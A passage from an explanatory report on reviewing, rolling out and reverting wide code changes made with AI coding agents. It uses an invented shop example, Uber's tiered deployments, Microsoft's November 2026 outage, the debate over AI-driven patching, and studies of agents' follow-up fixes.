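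The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An engineer who follows an AI tool's bad advice makes an AI-assisted change even if no AI wrote any code. The briefing note covered several months, while Amazon's statement was about the outages discussed at one meeting. Amazon may also have tightened approvals for its critical systems without any special rule for AI. The two sides contradict each other only on the sign-off rule itself, and the published accounts don't settle which is right.

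No account describes an agent or a person copying a fix to many places, so the dispute isn't evidence about generalized fixes. The outages were large, with a reported 120,000 lost orders on March 2 and 6.3 million on March 5, according to Canadian Occupational Safety. Amazon said that in the incident that involved an AI tool, its systems let one team's error have "broader impact than it should have". If that is right, it is better to base rules on a system's importance than on whether an AI helped, and the reported reset did base them on importance. After a separate interruption at its cloud business, Amazon similarly required peer review for access to production systems, which serve real customers.

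Senior sign-off is also less useful when the senior engineer doesn't know the code. In the shop, a junior programmer who wrote one of the retries last month would be a better reviewer than a senior one who has never seen them.

### How many of the 240 edits to read

Suppose the shop's agent submits its original edit of all 240 calls, and a reviewer decides to read 20 of them, chosen at random. On average, one of the 20 is faulty, because 20 × 12/240 = 1. This makes it sound as if the reviewer will probably find the problem, but the chance that all 20 come from the 228 harmless edits is

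(228/240) × (227/239) × … × (209/221) ≈ 0.34

The reviewer misses all 12 faulty edits about 34% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample must contain 52 edits, more than a fifth of the total.

Even a sample of 52 edits is enough only if the reviewer recognizes every lost retry in it. The comparison with `None` is on the line after the edit, so an ordinary diff will show it, but a reviewer who has just read 30 harmless edits may not think about it. If the reviewer notices only half of the faulty edits in the sample, the chance of missing the problem rises from 5% to about 25%.

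Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare faults. If only three of the 240 edits were wrong, the reviewer would need to read 151 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one were wrong, the reviewer would need to read 228, and it would be simpler to read them all.

Grouping the edits by context and reading one from each group is much quicker. The shop's calls form two groups: those that use the result directly in arithmetic and those that check it for `None`. The reviewer reads two edits, and one of them contains a lost retry. This would work just as well if the second group had three faulty edits instead of 12.

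This kind of review depends on the right grouping. An agent that treats `None` as always meaning "no discount" has no reason to group the comparisons with `None` separately. It might group the calls by page or team, and a reviewer who read one edit from each page could easily miss all 12 comparisons. Somebody other than the agent should choose the groups, or at least check how the agent chose them. The reviewer can test the groups by reading a few random edits from the largest one. If any of them handles the call's result differently from the others, the groups are wrong.

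A reviewer who finds one lost retry should reject the whole change instead of correcting only that site, because the other 11 faults have the same cause. The agent can then sort the calls again, taking into account what `None` can mean, and submit a new change.

### What strict review costs

The table uses invented numbers to compare how much of reviewers' time these methods take. Suppose that reading one edit takes two minutes, sorting the calls takes half an hour, and a reviewer recognizes every faulty edit. Suppose also, as in the earlier calculation, that one wide change in ten is based on the mistaken assumption. The last column shows the average time reviewers spend per bad change caught.

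| What the reviewer reads | Time per change | Chance of finding a lost retry if there are 12 | Time per bad change caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 edits | 8 hours | 100% | 80 hours |
| A random 52 | 1 hour 44 minutes | 95% | 18 hours |
| A random 20 | 40 minutes | 66% | 10 hours |
| One from each context group | 34 minutes, including the sorting | 100% if the groups are right | 6 hours |

Eighty hours is a lot of time to spend on a fault in a page that three employees use, but not on one that overcharges thousands of customers. Reading every edit can also catch a slip at a single site, such as a missing parenthesis, which someone who reads two edits will almost certainly miss. The table leaves out this benefit, which matters mainly when an agent has written each edit separately, because that is when such slips are most likely.

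Reviewers' patience is limited, too. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up part of his role because of the number of poor AI-written patches, which he said already wasted too much time. LLVM's rules refer to "scarce maintainer time" for the same reason. If every AI-assisted change needs a slow, thorough review, reviewers will start to skim, and dangerous changes will get no more attention than harmless ones.

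At Google, writing an edit and reviewing it once took comparable effort, which limited how much work one engineer could create for others. As Google's tools improved, a single engineer could easily send changes to many reviewers, so Google began requiring approval for the idea before the edits went out. Coding agents have now made wide edits easy for nearly every programmer. Requiring the same approval makes sense here, but the decision to generalize a fix should trigger it, however few files the fix touches.

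For most changes, a team could ask the agent for a one-paragraph plan, have the owner of the affected function read it, and then check one edit from each context group. In the shop, this would take less than an hour. Reading every edit is worth the time where a wrong one would be harmful and hard to notice, as with payments, passwords or the deletion of data. The shop's prices are in this category, so after the owner has approved the plan, its programmers might reasonably spend the eight hours reading every edit in the first wide change of this kind.

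Approval also takes time, and the known fault stays in the code until the change is approved. Chromium's two days are acceptable for a clean-up but not for a security hole that attackers are already using. In an emergency, the team can release the fix for the site where somebody has demonstrated the fault and send the plan for the other sites through a fast track like the one Chromium has for low-risk changes. The function's owner can still answer a question about `None` within minutes, so an emergency is a poor reason to skip that step.

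## Releasing in stages and undoing the change

After a change is merged into the codebase, customers keep using the old version until someone deploys the new one, which means building it and installing it on the machines that serve them. Many companies have automated deployment. Uber (2024) designed its deployment system to keep every service up to date with the main branch, the version of the code it releases from, without increasing the rate of incidents.

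Uber keeps one large repository for each of its main programming languages and builds hundreds or thousands of microservices (small programs that each do one job and communicate with the others) from each repository. *Controlling the Rollout of Large-Scale Monorepo Changes* describes how Uber deploys a merged commit. The system works out which services the commit affects, builds a new version of each, and installs it in stages. Before each stage, it can check that the new version has run long enough at the previous stage, that none of the service's alarms are active, and that the team that owns the service allows deployments at that hour.

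These checks cover one service at a time, so a fault in shared code can pass them in many services at once. Uber examined 500,000 commits to its Go repository and found that 1.4% affected more than 100 services and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. Such a commit might upgrade the library that almost all the Go services use to call one another. Uber doesn't consider these commits more likely to be wrong, but a mistake in one does far more damage.

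### Less important services go first

Many of Uber's services can detect a bad version and return to the previous one automatically. But a fault that sets off an alarm in one service may go unnoticed in another, so Uber made its deployment system combine the results. Each service has a tier, from 0 for the most critical to 5 for the least. A wide commit goes through them in this order:

1. Services in tier 5 install the new version.
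2. A program regularly counts successes and failures. A failure may be a service that won't start, an alarm about rising use of computing resources, or a missed performance target.
3. When enough services in the tier have succeeded, the next tier may begin, and so on up to tier 0.
4. If too many fail, the system flags the commit and notifies its author. From then on, no service can install the commit without a repair.

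Suppose a bad commit breaks all 100 services in tier 5, and each service has a 10% chance of detecting the fault (invented figures). If each service relied only on its own results, about ten would roll back and 90 would keep the fault, and much the same would happen in the more critical tiers. If the results were combined, ten reported failures out of 100 would probably stop the commit before it reached tier 4.

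A generalized fix that is wrong only in an unusual context is harder to stop. If it breaks five of the 100 services, the expected number of failures is 0.5, and the chance of seeing none is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A single failure might be mistaken for a routine temporary error. The early tiers may also contain none of the faulty sites. If the invented shop's 12 retries were all in its payment service, a successful release to less important services would not test them. A team can reduce this risk by including at least one service from each context group in the first stage.

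Splitting a change into shards creates another gap. Uber's system tracks individual commits, so if a team merged 50 shards separately, each might affect too few services to count as a wide change. Then a failure in one shard wouldn't hold back the other 49 unless somebody had linked them.

### How long to wait

Uber's first settings were too cautious. Every release contains everything merged up to that point, so while a service waits for evidence that a wide commit is safe, it can't automatically release newer work either. Important services fell far behind the main branch, and new features arrived late.

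Uber then built a simulator from past deployments and each team's settings. It predicted that, under the original settings, a rollout would finish in the week it started only if it began before 2 p.m. Pacific time on Monday. Even in the best case, tier 1 services would have to wait 40 hours. Uber set a 24-hour limit for all services and looked for settings that would gather as much evidence as possible within that time. In the simulator, some settings worked for rollouts starting Monday through Wednesday, and the first real rollouts matched the predictions well.

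The 24-hour limit reflects how long developers can reasonably wait, not how long faults take to appear. If a fault affects a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects one request in 10,000, an early stage that handles 2,000 requests has only an 18% chance of encountering it. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 requests, or 3/p, where p is the fraction of requests affected. Less critical services often have less traffic, so they may be a poor place to look for rare faults.

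Encountering a fault also doesn't help if nothing raises an alarm. The shop's faulty edit causes no crashes at the 12 retry sites and prevents crashes at the other 228, so a team monitoring only crashes would see an improvement. The share of orders with a discount would be misleading too. Customers without a discount can now complete their orders, so that share should fall even if every edit is correct. The number of retries would be a better measure because it would drop to zero at the 12 sites, but somebody would have to think to count them.

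### Microsoft's July update

A fault can also stay hidden long after a rollout ends. On November 12, 2026, many people lost access to their Exchange Online email, and other Microsoft 365 services also failed. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report.

Microsoft's preliminary report traced the outage to a July update for its network gateway servers, which handle traffic to these services. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But it contained a bug that made parts of a Windows process compete under heavy load for a lock that only one of them can hold at a time. This eventually used up the server's processing power and memory. The problem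 was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and the load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores.

According to Microsoft's final report (2026), three conditions set off the bug: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the workplace app Teams had moved to the same gateways, and it was the busiest time of day in North America. Without the bug, the servers should have coped with all three at once. (In its preliminary report, Microsoft had instead attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated problem that took nearly 14% of it out of service the day before.) When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to another, which then hit the same bug. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

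A staged rollout lasting 24 hours, like Uber's, or even a month would have ended long before November. A load test on the newer machines would have been much more likely to find the bug.

The bug's age also made it harder to remove. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, wrote that the company's normal ways of reversing a change could not work quickly because the bug was several months old. Reinstalling the previous version is usually the fastest remedy, but after three months that version may well contain the bug too. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behavior of the Windows code. Meanwhile, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as they came back.

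The system that controls a staged rollout can itself have bugs. After an earlier outage, Microsoft explained that it normally releases changes to five groups, or rings, over several days. The first ring contains no customer data, and the second only Microsoft's own users. According to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, a hidden defect made the release system misread its instructions and send a change to every ring at once.

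### The November 2026 outages

Microsoft's was one of many outages that month. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists a halt to flights across the United States, failures of Apple Pay and several banks, and the loss of an internal network for classified information at the National Security Agency (NSA). A common explanation was that organizations had rushed to install security patches for flaws that AI tools had found.

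The surge in patches is well established. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025, according to a count by the security firm Qualys cited in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a CNBC report cited in Forlini's *A failure of implementation* (2026).

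It is less certain that the patches caused the outages. The Washington Sun reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told members of Congress this, but the story rested on three anonymous sources, according to Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the claim misleading because it conflicted with official explanations from the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan and the NSA.

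Other officials partly supported the explanation. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that patching sometimes caused short-term disruption. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said there was no indication that the outages were related, but several organizations could still have had separate trouble with patches. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed "the SI", meaning superintelligence, in an interview quoted in *The Trump White House is starting to admit* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He presented this as his belief, and it is weak evidence about any particular failure.

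The strongest statement came on November 24, six days after Crosscheck's verdict, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly that real-time patching in response to AI was causing the recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan should know what happened at his own bank, but his remark is much less detailed than Microsoft's incident report and doesn't establish what happened at JPMorgan or the aviation agency. The outages may well have had different causes, and at least Microsoft's came from an update that was already months old.

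None of these accounts describes a coding agent generalizing a fix. They mainly describe AI finding flaws, and Forlini notes that it is unclear what the tools recommended or whether people approved changes in bulk. If Moynihan is right, the episode still illustrates the risk of wide, fast patching. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells security testing, told Reuters that emergency patches now reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. A staged rollout would slow these patches somewhat.

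Delaying a patch is also dangerous. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. But attackers were known to have used just 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. Organizations could therefore release most patches in stages and rush only those for flaws that attackers are using or seem likely to use. They will sometimes misjudge which flaws attackers will use next.

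### Full revert, partial revert or forward repair

When a release goes wrong, the quickest response is usually a rollback, which means running an earlier version of the software again. This stops the harm but also removes every other change made since that version, and the fault returns with the next release unless somebody removes it from the code. If the fault came from a wide change, a team can remove it with a full revert, which undoes all the edits; a partial revert, which undoes only some shards; or a forward repair, which keeps the change and corrects the faulty sites with new edits.

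Before any of these, the team has to know which change caused the fault. Buildkite, which sells software for building and testing code, describes an incident at Uber in which senior engineers spent several hours finding it by bisection. They tested a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeated this in whichever half contained the fault. Ten tests can find one bad commit among about 1,000. But new commits kept making the problem worse, so the team stopped all merging, and Uber had to postpone a launch. Bisection also needs a test that shows the fault, and nobody has one for a silent semantic change until somebody notices the damage.

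The choice among the three remedies depends on how the team divided the change. Suppose the invented shop had merged the agent's original 240 edits in 24 shards of ten, one shard per owner, and the 12 faulty edits were in 12 different shards.

| | Full revert | Partial revert | Forward repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits undone | 240 | 120 | 12 |
| Sites that can crash again | 228 | 108 | 0 |
| What the team must know | That the change is harmful | Which shards contain a fault | Why the edits are wrong, and where |
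| Main risk | The old fault returns everywhere | Some faulty shards stay in place | The repair is wrong too |

The partial revert undoes 108 correct edits here and requires almost as much knowledge as the forward repair. It would work much better if the shards followed the context groups, with all 12 retries in one shard. Dividing the change by owner makes it easier to review, however, and a team can keep that benefit and still make the change easier to undo by labeling each edit with its context group, whichever shard it is in.

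For the shop, a full revert is probably the best first step because an overcharge is worse than a crash and the team can revert before it understands the fault. It can then run the corrected codemod. Reverting a security fix could be reckless, since it would reopen every hole after attackers had been able to learn from the published patch where to look. In that case, the team might accept a few broken features while it prepares another fix.

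Reverting also gets harder with time. If programmers change 2% of the edited lines each week (another invented figure), after ten weeks they will have changed about 18%, or 44 of the 240. Version control software often can't automatically reverse an edit to a line that has since changed, so a person or an agent has to work through those sites one at a time.

New code may also depend on the change. Suppose the agent had changed `get_discount` itself to return 0 instead of `None`. Anyone who added a call in the following months could reasonably assume that the function always returned a number. Reverting that line would make those newer calls crash. Reverting an old change therefore requires the same search and testing as merging it did.

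### What a revert can't restore

A revert changes the code but not the data the faulty code has already written, just as Debian's repair left the weak keys in place. In the shop, the wrong prices may also have gone into invoices and the company's accounts.

Even finding the customers who paid too much is difficult. An order with a discount of 0 may belong to a customer who has no discount or to one whose record arrived late. The team could compare the orders with the discount records, but some of those records may have changed since. If the new code had logged the order number and the site each time `or 0` replaced a `None`, the team would have a short list to check. Such a log is worth adding before releasing a wide change that affects money or stored data, because nobody can recreate it afterwards.

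Sometimes the old code can't handle the new data, as in Google's move from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers. Once a system has assigned an identifier too large for 32 bits, the old code can't represent it correctly. A team can delay that point by first releasing code that reads both sizes and allowing larger numbers only later. The team can still revert until it allows them.

### Agents that build on earlier faults

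If nobody undoes a faulty change, later work starts from it. Pan, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), using 100 series of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from their own. The study tested five agent systems with two models each, producing 1,996 such pairs.

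Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code, and it fell for every combination of system and model. This gap is smaller than the 22 points Jin and colleagues found in their series of related bugs, perhaps because 55 of the 200 later tasks here were unrelated to the earlier ones. When a solution also had to pass the tests from all earlier tasks, the gap grew to 14 points.

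Pan and colleagues then looked for the cause. The evidence favors faults inherited from earlier tasks over the possibility that agent-written code is harder to work with in general. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's starting code already failed tests from earlier tasks, and only 1.9% of attempts from such code ended with all the tests passing. When the starting code passed those tests and hadn't already solved the next task, agents did about as well as they did from the developers' code (2.7 points better, within the margin of error).

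In one project, Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash split text into lines in a way that failed the first task's tests. In the second task it reused the faulty logic and failed again, though it solved that task when it started from the developers' code. Similarly, an agent that adds a new page to the shop will see `get_discount(c) or 0` throughout the codebase and may sensibly follow that convention, even if the new page needs a retry. Reverting the original commit would not remove the new page's copy, so the team also has to search for copies made since.

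Pan and colleagues recommend that agents make sure all earlier tests still pass before they finish. This is good advice, but it wouldn't have been enough in their experiment, where the agents never saw the tests used to evaluate them.

### Who makes the follow-up fixes

The same agent often returns to repair its own change. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests by five coding agents and by people in popular open-source projects. They looked for fixes merged within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. People and a language model then judged whether each fix repaired the earlier change.

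Of the agents' changes, 4.5% needed a follow-up fix. Among changes from the same period, the figure was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds that a change needed a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes arrived in the first week.

Of the 263 fixes to agents' changes, the agent that made the change opened 69.6%, a person opened 27.4%, and a different agent opened the rest. People opened 38% of the fixes to Codex's changes but only 5% of those to GitHub Copilot's. Similarly, people opened 89% of the fixes to changes made by people, whether their own or someone else's.

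The agents' changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the rates may differ for current agents. The rates also include only faults that somebody noticed and repaired within a month. That would have excluded the Microsoft bug and might also exclude the shop's lost retries.

"The same agent" here means the same product, such as Codex. A person may have found the fault and told the agent to repair it, so the high share of repairs by the same agent doesn't show that agents notice their own mistakes. In the shop, somebody might report one overcharged customer, and the agent might restore the retry on that page and open a follow-up fix. This would count as a completed repair in the study, even though the other 11 retries were still broken. Whoever assigns the repair should therefore ask again for a list of related sites.
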